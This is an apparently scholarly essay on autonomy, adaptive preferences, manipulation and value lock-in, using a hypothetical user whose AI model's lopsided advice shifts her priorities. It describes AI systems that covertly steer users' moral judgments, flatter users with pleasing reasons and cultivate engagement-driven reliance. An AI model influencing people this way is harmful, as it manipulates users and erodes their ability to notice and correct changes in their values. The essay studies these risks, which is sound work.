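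The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main objection to accounts of autonomy that require independence from other people's control. A woman may think hard and then freely join a strict religious order. If that makes her non-autonomous, the word "autonomous" seems to apply only to ways of life the theorist approves of. Defenders reply that a purely procedural notion cannot explain why autonomy is worth having, and that a theory can include a few modest values that reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept. These might include minimal self-respect but would not include having no superiors.

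Similar disagreements arise over adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available. Jon Elster's example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that he does not want them. Elster thinks this preference is not autonomous, because the fox's inability to get the grapes produced it without his deciding on it. He contrasts the fox with someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. Prunkl suggests that AI systems could produce adaptive preferences too, because they select the options that people see.

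Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), considers people whose preferences have adapted to hardship. One, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln in India for years, for less pay than the men, and did not complain because she saw no alternative. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction does not prove they have what they are entitled to. She judges their situation by a list of things everyone should be able to have or do, such as enjoying good health and having some control over their surroundings.

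Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), agrees that some adapted preferences are bad for the people who hold them but denies that these people generally lack autonomy. A woman who gives her husband the best food may be making a sensible bargain in a household where she depends on his goodwill, and she may care a great deal about her own health. If outsiders assume she has no will of her own, they will feel entitled to overrule her. Khader therefore defines the troubling preferences as those that harm a person's basic well-being, that formed in conditions bad for well-being, and that the person would probably revise on reflection and in better conditions. Outsiders need to talk with the woman to find out whether her preferences fit this definition.

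Irene's life is comfortable, but Khader's warning applies to her too. Her husband might say that her ambition is "just the app talking" because he would rather not discuss who looks after the children.

### Taking part in the change

Nora Ammann applies such questions to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She calls a change in values legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are. She proposes that legitimacy depends largely on how far the person whose values changed determined the process and could still slow, stop or redirect it.

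Three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring at first but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts. He could stop whenever he liked. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Finley, who had no particular view of jazz, becomes obsessed with it after a recommender system shows them video after video. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's falls in between, because nobody coerced them, but they never set out to appreciate jazz and the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

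Daniel's suspicion matters because it gives him a reason to begin. Ammann takes this idea from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people can rationally work towards a value they do not yet fully grasp. Irene would resemble Daniel if she had felt for years that she was neglecting her abilities and had asked the assistant to help her become more ambitious. In the story, though, she asked about projects and lunches, and the change in her values came with the answers.

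But people absorb the values of those around them all the time. Someone who joins a new firm or circle of friends may at first only pretend to share its values. Pretending is tiring and others see through it, so after a while the values become real. Few people plan this, and it usually does no harm. If Finley's passivity makes the change suspect, then most of what anyone values seems suspect too.

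Ammann can reply that legitimacy comes in degrees and that joining a group usually leaves plenty of room to change course. A newcomer at a law firm still sees her old friends, and her colleagues disagree with one another about what matters. This reply works, but it means that passivity alone is not the problem. An assistant that someone consults alongside many other advisers is much like another colleague. It becomes more worrying when it replaces the others, as it may have done if Irene stopped discussing her decisions with her husband.

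Some changes are also worth making even though people can't stop halfway, just as it may be dangerous to stop in the middle of a rope bridge. Ammann accepts that her criterion will rule out some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button. She thinks giving up the criterion would risk something much worse.

Her criterion also restricts attempts to preserve people's values. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a short version of the same argument, holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. If Irene had been growing more ambitious for reasons of her own, an assistant would also have been wrong to keep steering her back to Sunday lunch.

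### Verdicts on Irene

The theories disagree about Irene partly because they ask for different facts.

| Account | Are her new priorities her own? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes, because she wants her ambition to guide her | Finding that she is seriously torn about it |
| Dworkin | Probably, if the advice helped her to reflect | Evidence that the advice made her worse at questioning her own motives |
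| Christman | Yes, if an honest account of the two years would not alienate her from them | Her rejecting the ambition once she understood how it arose |
| Mele | Mostly, because she weighed the advice herself | Evidence that omissions did most of the work and that she cannot now shed the ambition |
| Constitutive relational accounts | It depends on her standing and her trust in her own judgment | Learning that she cannot decide without the assistant, or that someone else controls her choices |
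| Elster | Yes, if time with her family was still available | Learning that she lost interest only after her job had made such time impossible |
| Ammann | Partly, because she could have stopped but did not set out to change | An earlier wish to become more ambitious, or evidence that she had no way of noticing the drift |

Suppose Irene now sees the record of her conversations and doesn't mind that the advice was lopsided. On Frankfurt's account, the ambition was already hers, and on Christman's it probably would be too. Mele and Ammann still have a reason for doubt, because they think lopsided advice can matter even if she doesn't object to it.

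If she is appalled instead, Frankfurt and Christman both conclude that the ambition is not hers. On Frankfurt's account, it was hers until she read the record and stopped endorsing it. Christman's account implies that it was never hers, because she would have rejected it at any point if she had known how it arose. Christman's answer seems better here, because Frankfurt's would give a company that wanted its users to remain autonomous a reason to withhold such records from them.

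Some of the disagreement also disappears once we separate two decisions that depend on these verdicts. Irene's family has to decide how to treat her now. Quante's presumption and Khader's warning both favour taking her at her word, while making sure she knows what the assistant did. The company has to decide whether the assistant should keep giving lopsided advice to other people. Irene's contentment is little help with that decision, and the facts that concern Mele and Ammann matter more. We can consistently respect her new values and still think the process that produced them should stop.

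### Whether being able to go back is part of autonomy

Ammann holds that being able to correct course while a change is under way is part of what makes the change legitimate. This is different from being able to undo it later. Irene could have closed the app on any of those evenings, even if she could not now recover the closeness she had with her children. But each evening she judged the advice by priorities that had already moved a little, so her reasons for stopping weakened. If being able to correct course means only that nobody is preventing it, almost every chatbot user has that ability. The criterion is useful only if it also requires that the person can notice how she is changing.

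Dworkin's 1988 book also makes a capacity for change part of autonomy, which it defines as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and preferences and to accept them or try to change them. Someone who tried to change and failed could still meet this definition. Mele counts being unable to shed a value against autonomy only when the person also acquired it in a way that bypassed their own control. The constitutive relational accounts that require real alternatives also treat some freedom to live differently as part of autonomy, though this need not include the ability to recover one's old values.

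Frankfurt says the willing addict's craving is his own even though he could never lose it, so owning a desire does not require being able to give it up. But Frankfurt also says the addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Similarly, Irene's ambition could be her own even if it were permanent, but her will would be free only if she could have put her family first had she wanted to.

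On Christman's account, whether a person can reverse a value is only evidence of whether they hold it autonomously. A father who could not stop loving his children if he tried is no less autonomous, because his love does not feel foreign to him. But if Irene kept trying to care less about work and was distressed each time she failed, that would suggest she was alienated from her ambition.

Elster also treats reversibility as evidence, but as evidence that a preference merely adapted to circumstances. Such preferences tend to change back when the circumstances do, whereas preferences that come from learning tend to last. If someone lowered the branch, the fox would probably want the grapes again. A woman who has lived in both the country and the city and learned that she prefers the city will not change her mind just because she spends another year in the country. Khader's definition also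 includes the likelihood that the person would revise her preference in better conditions.

Suppose Irene works shorter hours for six months and her old interest in her family returns. Ammann would find this reassuring, since it suggests she had been able to change course all along. Elster would see it as a sign that her ambition had been an adjustment to a busy schedule. If the interest did not return, she might have lost the ability to go back, or she might have learned what she really wanted.

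## What counts as manipulation

Irene's husband might say that the assistant manipulated her. He would be objecting to how it influenced her, so his complaint would stand even if she returned to her old priorities within a week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. They disagree about how it differs from harmless influences that are also neither, such as dressing well for an interview. The choice of definition matters in practice because it determines whether much or very little of what feeds and chatbots do counts as manipulation.

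### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The weakness may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or a personal one, such as a teenager's insecurity. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy, since people can't take account of an influence they don't know about when they make up their minds.

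Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation can also happen in the open. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She had no plans to have children, and she knows exactly why the advertisements appear, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the advertisers are manipulating her. He also argues that whether a salesman manipulates a customer by playing on his pride should depend on what the salesman does. If manipulation had to be hidden, it would also depend on whether the customer noticed.

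Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the influence and failed. This explains the salesman well, since his attempt didn't succeed. It works less well for Zaire, because the advertisements did affect her. A defender could say that she knows why she sees them but not how seeing them every day changes what feels normal to her. But by that standard nearly all influence is hidden, since people seldom know exactly how anything changes their minds.

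### Influence that bypasses or subverts reason

On another view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine. Ordinary manipulation rarely works like this, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about what to do. If the definition instead covers every influence that isn't rational, it includes graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative.

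The philosopher Massimo Renzo replies that manipulators exploit people's reasoning rather than bypass it. They interfere with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that her own thinking serves their ends. For Renzo, this is a way of using someone merely as a means. Graphic warnings don't do this, because they help smokers respond to a reason they already have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of this kind must specify which reasons count, such as moral reasons, self-interested reasons or those the person recognises. The problem is worse when the influence changes someone's values. Suppose an AI companion leads a man to care more about status than friendship. By his new standards, a promotion is a good reason to miss a friend's wedding, and he responds to that reason correctly.

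### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. By these ideals, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should fit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The definition also covers some true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells you about recent plane crashes because he doesn't want you to board a plane.

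Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account influencer-centred, meaning that the ideals that matter are those of the person doing the influencing. In a case that Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice cancels a trip to New York after her father spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. He sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, so by his own standards he has not tried to give her a faulty emotion. Other philosophers ask whether the emotion really is faulty, which requires someone to decide how guilty Janice should feel.

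Nagging is a difficult case for both versions. A teenager can nag his mother for a new phone without giving her any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle revised his theory to define manipulation as inducing any kind of mistake, including acting against one's own better judgment. Under this definition, the teenager manipulates his mother if she buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea, but not if she sensibly decides that peace at home is worth the money. On this theory, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Critics doubt that this explains why people often feel violated when they discover they have been manipulated.

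### Influence that ignores reasons

According to Klenk, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses his method without caring whether it shows her any reasons for it. For example, notifications from the meditation app Headspace would be manipulative if its designers chose them only to increase use of the app, but not if the designers chose them because they showed users why meditating was worthwhile. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but changed the word to "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care.

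This definition covers Zaire's advertisements and Janice's father, but it also covers a father who gets his toddler into her coat by making it a race, and much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this. He says that manipulation in his sense is often permissible, and that when it is wrong, it is wrong because it does nothing to help people see and act on their reasons. His reply is consistent, but it means that a feed can be manipulative without anything being wrong with it.

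### Nudges that adapt to each person

A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges customers towards it. Susser and colleagues think even this may be manipulative, though possibly justified, because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias. Defenders of nudges point out that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

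In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) argues that software has created a different kind of nudge, the hypernudge. In Yeung's account, software finds patterns nobody would otherwise notice in large amounts of data. It uses them to shape what people see when they make a decision, steering them in the direction its designers prefer. Unlike the fruit display, such a system can arrange the options differently for each person and rearrange them after every response.

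The best reason to treat hypernudges as a separate kind seems to be that personalisation makes the influence harder to discover, even though each step may be only an ordinary nudge based on how the person responded to the last. Anyone can photograph the canteen, and its customers can compare notes because they all saw the same display. But companies that personalise everything may produce so many versions that, as Carroll and colleagues note, they can't monitor them all or recover them later.

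### Manipulation that nobody intended

Suppose an app tests many notifications and keeps the one that gets people to open it most often. That notification makes lonely users feel left out. If a designer had chosen it because it had that effect, we would call it manipulation. But the designers may never have thought of the effect, and the software doesn't have intentions like a person's.

Human cases suggest that manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't realise that she does this to make them feel guilty. Her case is of limited help with the app, because she does have an unconscious motive.

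Some philosophers conclude that software like this cannot manipulate, or can do so only in a loose sense. Others attribute the manipulation to the designers, who they say should have taken more care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) attributes the designer's intention to the system, but acknowledges that this is harder when the system acts independently of its designer. Klenk considers whether a machine could ever avoid manipulating people, since to do so it would have to aim to show them reasons, and most AI systems could not even understand causes. He wrote before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely used. LLMs can now explain reasons fluently, but training may still have led them to give whichever reasons please the user.

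*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests another test, which is whether the influence is accidental. This test seems the most useful. The app keeps sending that notification because of its effect on users, so the effect is not accidental, even though nobody planned it. If a chatbot mentions careers more often than families only because its training texts did, any effect on users is accidental.

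### How to measure the elements of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation by AI depend on four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers could try to measure each in the app.

Engineers can look for an incentive to change users by drawing a causal diagram. In the app's case, one arrow runs from the notification to the user's feeling of being left out, and another runs from that feeling to her opening the app, which raises the score the system is trained to increase. A system may have this incentive and still not act on it. A system can also manipulate without the incentive, as when an LLM imitates manipulative characters from novels in its training data.

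Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not the system is conscious. One way to test for intent is to change the effect and see whether the behaviour changes too. Engineers could retrain the app on simulated users who don't open it when they feel left out. If the app then stopped sending the notification, that would suggest it had been sending it to make people feel left out and open the app. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

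To measure covertness, researchers can ask users whether they noticed the influence. But users may be wrong, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Researchers can also test whether users can predict what the system will do, though someone might predict every notification without knowing how it affects her.

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) consider covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warn that it fails for guilt trips. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Zaire fits neither description, because she never agreed to the advertisements and nobody is forcing her to do anything.

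An influence causes harm if the person would have been better off without it. For a feed, "without" could mean posts in chronological order, posts in random order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and each comparison may give a different result. Researchers also have to judge which changes in a person are bad. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. Both answers have the weakness seen in Bob's case, because the platform may have shaped either of them.

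### Four kinds of influence

The definitions disagree about the kinds of influence that the experiments studied.

| Influence | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Bypassing or subverting reason | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feed ranked by engagement | Yes for extra scrolling, if it exploits a weakness; no for political shifts that nobody intended | Partly, because ranking steers attention without giving reasons | Only if someone means to distort what users feel or notice | Yes for extra scrolling; no for political shifts that nobody aimed at |
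| A chatbot secretly told to shift moral judgments | Probably, if users' trust in its neutrality counts as a weakness | Mostly no, because it offers reasons that users can weigh | Partly, if it relies on users' false belief that it is neutral | Probably, if it argues for whichever side will change the user's answer |
| An openly persuasive chatbot that uses accurate facts | No | No, if the facts give a fair picture | No, if the facts give a fair picture | Yes, if its designers chose facts only because facts persuade |
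| A neutral assistant whose emphasis shifts priorities | No, because nobody intended the shift | Partly, because users can't weigh what it leaves out | No, because nobody is trying to distort anything | No, because nobody aimed at the shift |

The feed gets a split verdict because the company aims to keep people scrolling, while a change in their political attitudes may be a side effect. Showing that a feed manipulates people into staying online is therefore not enough to show that it manipulates their politics. (The people who write the posts may do that, and they may be quite open about it.)

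The secret chatbot resembles the one in the Hong Kong experiment, which argued for leniency or strictness depending on the participant's first rating. The Hong Kong chatbot's arguments may have been good, but it did not choose its side because that side was right. Even the openly persuasive chatbot may be manipulative by Klenk's definition. An LLM that argued for a Canadian candidate won more votes when it could use facts, so a campaign manager with no interest in voters' reasons would still tell it to use facts. It seems odd to call accurate information manipulative because of why someone provided it, but the motive still matters because this campaign manager would use falsehoods if they worked better.

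The influence of the neutral assistant, and of Irene's, mostly doesn't count as manipulation. The influence of Irene's assistant may still have been harmful, but manipulation is the wrong name for the problem. It would become manipulation if the company learned that the assistant favoured careers and kept it that way because users liked it, since the effect would then no longer be accidental.

Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. We can identify the feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. For the feed, that feature might be the way the ranking exploits compulsive habits. For the secret chatbot it is the hidden aim, and for the assistant it is what the advice leaves out.

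### Manipulation and irreversibility

Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works, not on whether its effects can be reversed. A booking site that falsely claims to have only one room left may manipulate a traveller into paying too much, though the sense of urgency is gone by the next day. An accurate film about slaughterhouses may make someone a vegetarian for life without manipulating them.

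Some losses are permanent even if the person's values never change. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that a platform that keeps people online against their wishes may only stop them from doing a load of laundry on one evening, but over time it may take up years of their lives.

Concealment could make a change in values harder to reverse. Suppose one woman comes to put her career first because a book convinced her, and another because an assistant kept bringing up her career. If the first woman hears years later that the book's evidence was wrong, she knows which of her opinions to reconsider. The second thinks she reached her view on her own, so similar news about the assistant might not seem relevant to her. Susser and colleagues observe that people discover manipulation only afterwards, if at all.

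A hidden influence can fade without anyone noticing it, as the shift in priorities did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. Finding out about an influence doesn't necessarily undo its effect. In the autocomplete experiment, telling people right after they finished writing that the tool was biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions. They learned that the tool favoured one side, but they didn't learn which of their own thoughts had come from it, so they couldn't reconsider those thoughts.

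A change in values might be easier to reverse if the person discovers that it came from manipulation than if it came about honestly. Someone who learns that a company secretly steered her may feel deceived and re-examine her new beliefs, which she would have no such reason to do if a good argument had convinced her. Concealment may therefore delay reversal and discovery may speed it up, so the overall effect would depend on how often people find out.

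An experiment could separate these effects. A chatbot would make the same case to every participant, but only a random half would know its aim. A week later, the researchers would tell a random half of the others what the chatbot had been trying to change. If concealment makes reversal harder, the shift after several months should be largest among those who never found out.

Some manipulation also weakens a person's ability to resist further manipulation. Gaslighting, for instance, makes someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's. Like a decline in moral judgment, this is hard for her to notice and therefore hard to reverse. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period could have an incentive to create such reliance. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender can't make a user addicted in a single step but could over many, and that such slow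 effects may go undetected unless someone monitors for them.

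## Whether a lasting change is a loss, and how much irreversibility matters

Some changes in values ought to last. For most of history, people in many parts of the world accepted slavery as normal, and today almost nobody defends it. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 except as a punishment for crime, would be extremely hard to repeal, and few people consider that a fault. So a change can be hard to undo without being for the worse. Whether it is for the worse depends partly on what makes one set of values better than another, and philosophers disagree about that.

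### What makes one set of values better than another

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, slavery was wrong even where nobody objected to it, and a society that came to accept it again would have lost knowledge. Values can also move towards the truth. If Irene, the pharmacist whose assistant kept bringing up her career, had been neglecting her talents, her new priorities may be an improvement, even if nobody intended them and she can't go back.

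Realists face the difficulty of telling whether a change has brought people's values closer to the moral truth. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that if natural selection shaped our values, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to match moral truths that exist independently of us. A similar worry applies to a system trained on clicks or users' approval. This training doesn't reward the system for leading people towards true values, so realists have little reason to expect the system to do so. They might still hope that an LLM improves people's values by introducing them to good arguments, as a library can.

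Subjectivists think values depend on the attitudes of some person or group. Irene's change was a loss by her old priorities and a gain by her new ones, so a subjectivist has to decide which standpoint counts. Some subjectivists appeal to what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. That helps if the assistant misled her about her prospects, but the old Irene and the new one might disagree even if they both knew all the facts.

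A subjectivist can condemn slavery as strongly as anyone, but when she calls its abolition progress, she means progress by standards such as her own. Critics find this too weak, because a society that brought slavery back could call that progress by its own standards. She can reply that enslaved people objected all along, and if everyone's attitudes count, their objections counted against slavery even before slaveholders changed their minds.

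Constructivists think the right values are the ones people would reach through a sound procedure of reflection. John Rawls gives the best-known example, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They would hardly agree to slavery, since any of them might turn out to be a slave. Constructivists go further than Ammann, who holds that a change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way. They think the procedure also makes the result correct.

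Constructivists have the most direct reason to worry about irreversibility. On their view, a chatbot that makes Irene unable to take an objection seriously does more damage, even if her priorities stay the same, than one that changes her priorities but leaves her able to question them. But constructivists have to say what sound reflection is, and people's values affect how they answer. For example, a monk might insist on prayer and silence, and an economist on listing the costs and benefits.

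### The argument from option value

People who can't settle these questions still have to decide what to do, and economists have an argument for caution. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, considered irreversible decisions with uncertain effects, such as whether to build on a wilderness. Building now destroys the wilderness for good, while waiting lets the owners build later, when they may know more. Waiting therefore has extra value, called option value, because it keeps both choices open.

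The same reasoning can apply to values. Suppose the people of a remote island are considering AI tutors that would make their children care more about achievement and less about tradition. The tutors would bring an immediate benefit of 10 because the children would do better at school. Twenty years later, the change in values would turn out to be worth either 40, if the island prospers, or −40, if the young people leave and the community falls apart. Both outcomes are equally likely.

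| Choice | Benefit now | Later, if it turns out well | Later, if it turns out badly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 10 | 40 | −40 | 10 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Adopt reversibly | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 |

If the islanders forgot that they could learn more, they would see an average benefit of 10 from adopting and nothing from refusing, and would adopt. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), option value measures what such a calculation leaves out. If X is what the change proves to be worth later, then

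option value = average of max(X, 0) − max(average of X, 0).

In this example, the difference is 20 − 0 = 20. It can never be negative, because choosing after learning the facts is at least as good as choosing before.

A positive option value doesn't mean waiting is always best. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) correct a critic who had confused the two claims, and they quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. If the tutors brought an immediate benefit of 25, adopting them irreversibly would be worth 25, which is more than the 20 from waiting.

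Reversing a change usually has a downside of its own. If the downside of undoing the tutors' influence is c, adopting is worth 30 − c/2 to the islanders, since they would undo it only in the bad case. That is better than waiting as long as c is below 20. Once c reaches 40, undoing the influence is as bad as living with the result, so the change might as well be irreversible.

The table also assumes that the islanders will learn the answer while they wait. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this from cases where people can learn only by going ahead. A biologist can study a forest's plants without felling it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil. Changes in values often seem more like the oil case, because it is hard to know what a more ambitious life is like without living one. If the islanders could learn nothing by waiting, refusing would be worth 0 and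 adopting 10.

They could do better with a trial. If one child in 20 had a tutor and the rest waited for the results, the expected total would be 19.5, with 0.5 from the children in the trial and 19 from the others. Fisher and Hanemann point out that such calculations depend on how much development it takes to get the information. If one ambitious child in a class of 20 leaves the island, the community may not change much, so the trial might miss the harm that would follow if they all left. The trial also puts the risk on a few children for everyone else's benefit.

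### When the change alters the judge

Fisher states that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the person deciding is assumed to learn in the meantime. With land, someone who waits a year to find out what a forest is worth will still have much the same standards. But children who grow up with the tutors will judge the results by values they got from the tutors. They may see the empty villages and think that staying would have been a waste of their talents.

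Let p be the probability that, if the change turns out badly by the islanders' present standards, the next generation won't see it as bad and so won't reverse it. Adopting reversibly is then worth 30 − 20p by those standards. If p is 1, it is worth 10, the same as adopting irreversibly, even though the next generation could still reverse the change. Waiting is better if p is more than a half. The islanders therefore need to know how likely their children are to want to reverse the change, as well as whether they could.

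Economists have dealt with part of this problem. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about what people will prefer in future can be a powerful reason for conservation. For example, our grandchildren may love forests more than we do. The island's problem is harder because the decision helps produce the preferences people will later use to judge it.

The next generation may have learned something. A realist can say that the tutors may have helped the children see what is valuable, much as an education does. A constructivist would ask whether the children can still consider tradition fairly. For a subjectivist who takes the islanders' present standpoint, the children's approval shows only that the influence worked. The islanders' own judgment isn't neutral either, because their upbringing made them traditional.

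Some evidence can help whichever generation is right. Both generations can agree on whether the young people left, whether the old are lonely, and whether the tutors' promises about careers came true. People who lived by the new values for some years and then returned to the old ones could also describe both lives. They would be an unusual group, since those who liked the new life would have stayed in it, but they would know things that neither the children nor the grandparents know.

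### Holding on to values that should change

If the islanders refuse all influence on their values, they also refuse influence that would improve those values. If a merchant in eighteenth-century Liverpool had had an AI assistant that learned his values from his letters and accounts, it would have found him profitable investments in slave ships and, if he wanted reassurance, arguments for feeling at ease about them. Like Charlie's therapy chatbot, it would have served him faithfully and made him less likely ever to change his mind.

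Ammann argues that a system that prevents legitimate changes in values takes away some of people's freedom, because people shape their own lives partly by coming to care about new things. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that because people have often been wrong about morality, they should act on their best present views while protecting their ability to revise them.

Her account of how AI could prevent such changes relies on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. For example, a company might write down what it wants in new employees and have an AI system rank applicants by that list. A person reading the applications might come across an odd one and realise that they care about something nobody had thought to list. The AI system is better at ranking applicants by the list, so the company never makes this kind of discovery. After a few years, the managers may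 find it hard to imagine wanting anything that isn't on the list.

One could object that people want to change only their views about how to realise their deepest values, never the values themselves. A man who cares about everyone's welfare may be glad to learn that he was wrong about prisons, but he wouldn't want to stop caring. That may be true, but the Liverpool merchant might also have said that he wouldn't want to stop caring about his honour or his profits. People often don't know which of their values they would keep after thinking them over, so an assistant that preserves whatever its user treats as fundamental will preserve some mistakes.

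In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants pull people towards their past values, and the results suggest that users would have trouble noticing this. With an assistant four times as influential as the default, a person's values are 100 steps behind changing conditions instead of 40. But the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is ten steps in both cases, because she and the assistant fall behind together. If she judges an assistant by how well it understands her, as people in this model do, the more influential one will seem no worse. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

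They also consider what happens if a society's institutions follow its members' values. Let k be the fraction by which conditions move towards the population's average values at each step. As before, a is the strength of the assistants' influence, u the rate at which they update and e the rate at which people learn from experience. The speed at which the whole society changes is then

speed = outside pressure for change / (1 + (k/e)(1 + a/u)).

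If k and e are both 0.05, society moves at half the speed of the outside pressure when there are no assistants, at a third with the default assistants, and at a sixth with assistants four times as influential. When people change slowly, so do laws and schools, which then give people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

The proposed remedy is an assistant that weakens its influence and updates faster when its user is out of step with conditions. Someone would have to measure how far out of step the user is, which requires knowing what values the conditions favour. Being in step can also be morally wrong, as it was for the Liverpool merchant. So the model supports a warning about slow change more strongly than it supports this remedy, which depends on knowing which way people should move.

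### Lock-in on the largest scale

The philosopher William MacAskill fears that AI could permanently lock in humanity's values. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses a definition of global value lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in occurs when the range of values that powerful people or systems might end up with becomes much narrower, and it becomes very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside that range, even if they could.

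Until now, rulers have died, and they have had little control over what the next generation believed. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as people's, could remove both limits. A government might give an AGI the task of enforcing its constitution forever and keep copies of the original system to check that later versions had not drifted. Parents or AI developers might choose their successors' values precisely. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances mainly as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may happen similarly. Generational replacement can make a bad change hard to reverse, but it has also helped societies get rid of bad values.

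MacAskill's remedy in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is a "long reflection", in which humanity would debate, perhaps for centuries, what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. He admits that this is paradoxical, since people would have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in. The long reflection is close to constructivism in practice, but a realist could support it as the best way to find the truth.

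The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) that long life doesn't make values stable, since firms, cities and nations can last for centuries while their values change. He also thinks that trying to protect a long reflection could cause lock-in, because a central power strong enough to protect it would also be strong enough to freeze the values it preferred. MacAskill's later essay partly answers the first point by describing how an AGI could check itself against stored copies, which no city has been able to do, but the second point still seems strong.

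Others doubt that reformers like MacAskill have the right to organise such a process. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, writes that they act as legislators for humanity without its consent. MacAskill wants to preserve a variety of values and favour open-minded ones, but Schliesser thinks real pluralism also means tolerating close-minded people who don't want to explore. The islanders might be such people. An earlier post in the series, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting the institutions that keep cultures diverse. The correction is useful even to someone who doesn't expect AGI to rule anyone, because laws and schools will affect how much the same assistant narrows people's values in different countries.

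### What caution can cost

In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the British slave trade gradually. Parliament did not abolish it until 1807, and in the meantime British ships carried hundreds of thousands more people across the Atlantic. Nothing could undo the delay for them. In the table for the island, refusing looks safe because waiting loses only the first 10 points, and the islanders can adopt the tutors later. But the children who were six when the debate began will be adults when it ends, and if the tutors would have been good for them, they will have permanently missed that benefit.

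Option value doesn't conflict with this objection if whoever calculates it counts what is lost by waiting. People may overlook this loss because they favour what they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. Of those with very reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58.3% wanted to keep what they had, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

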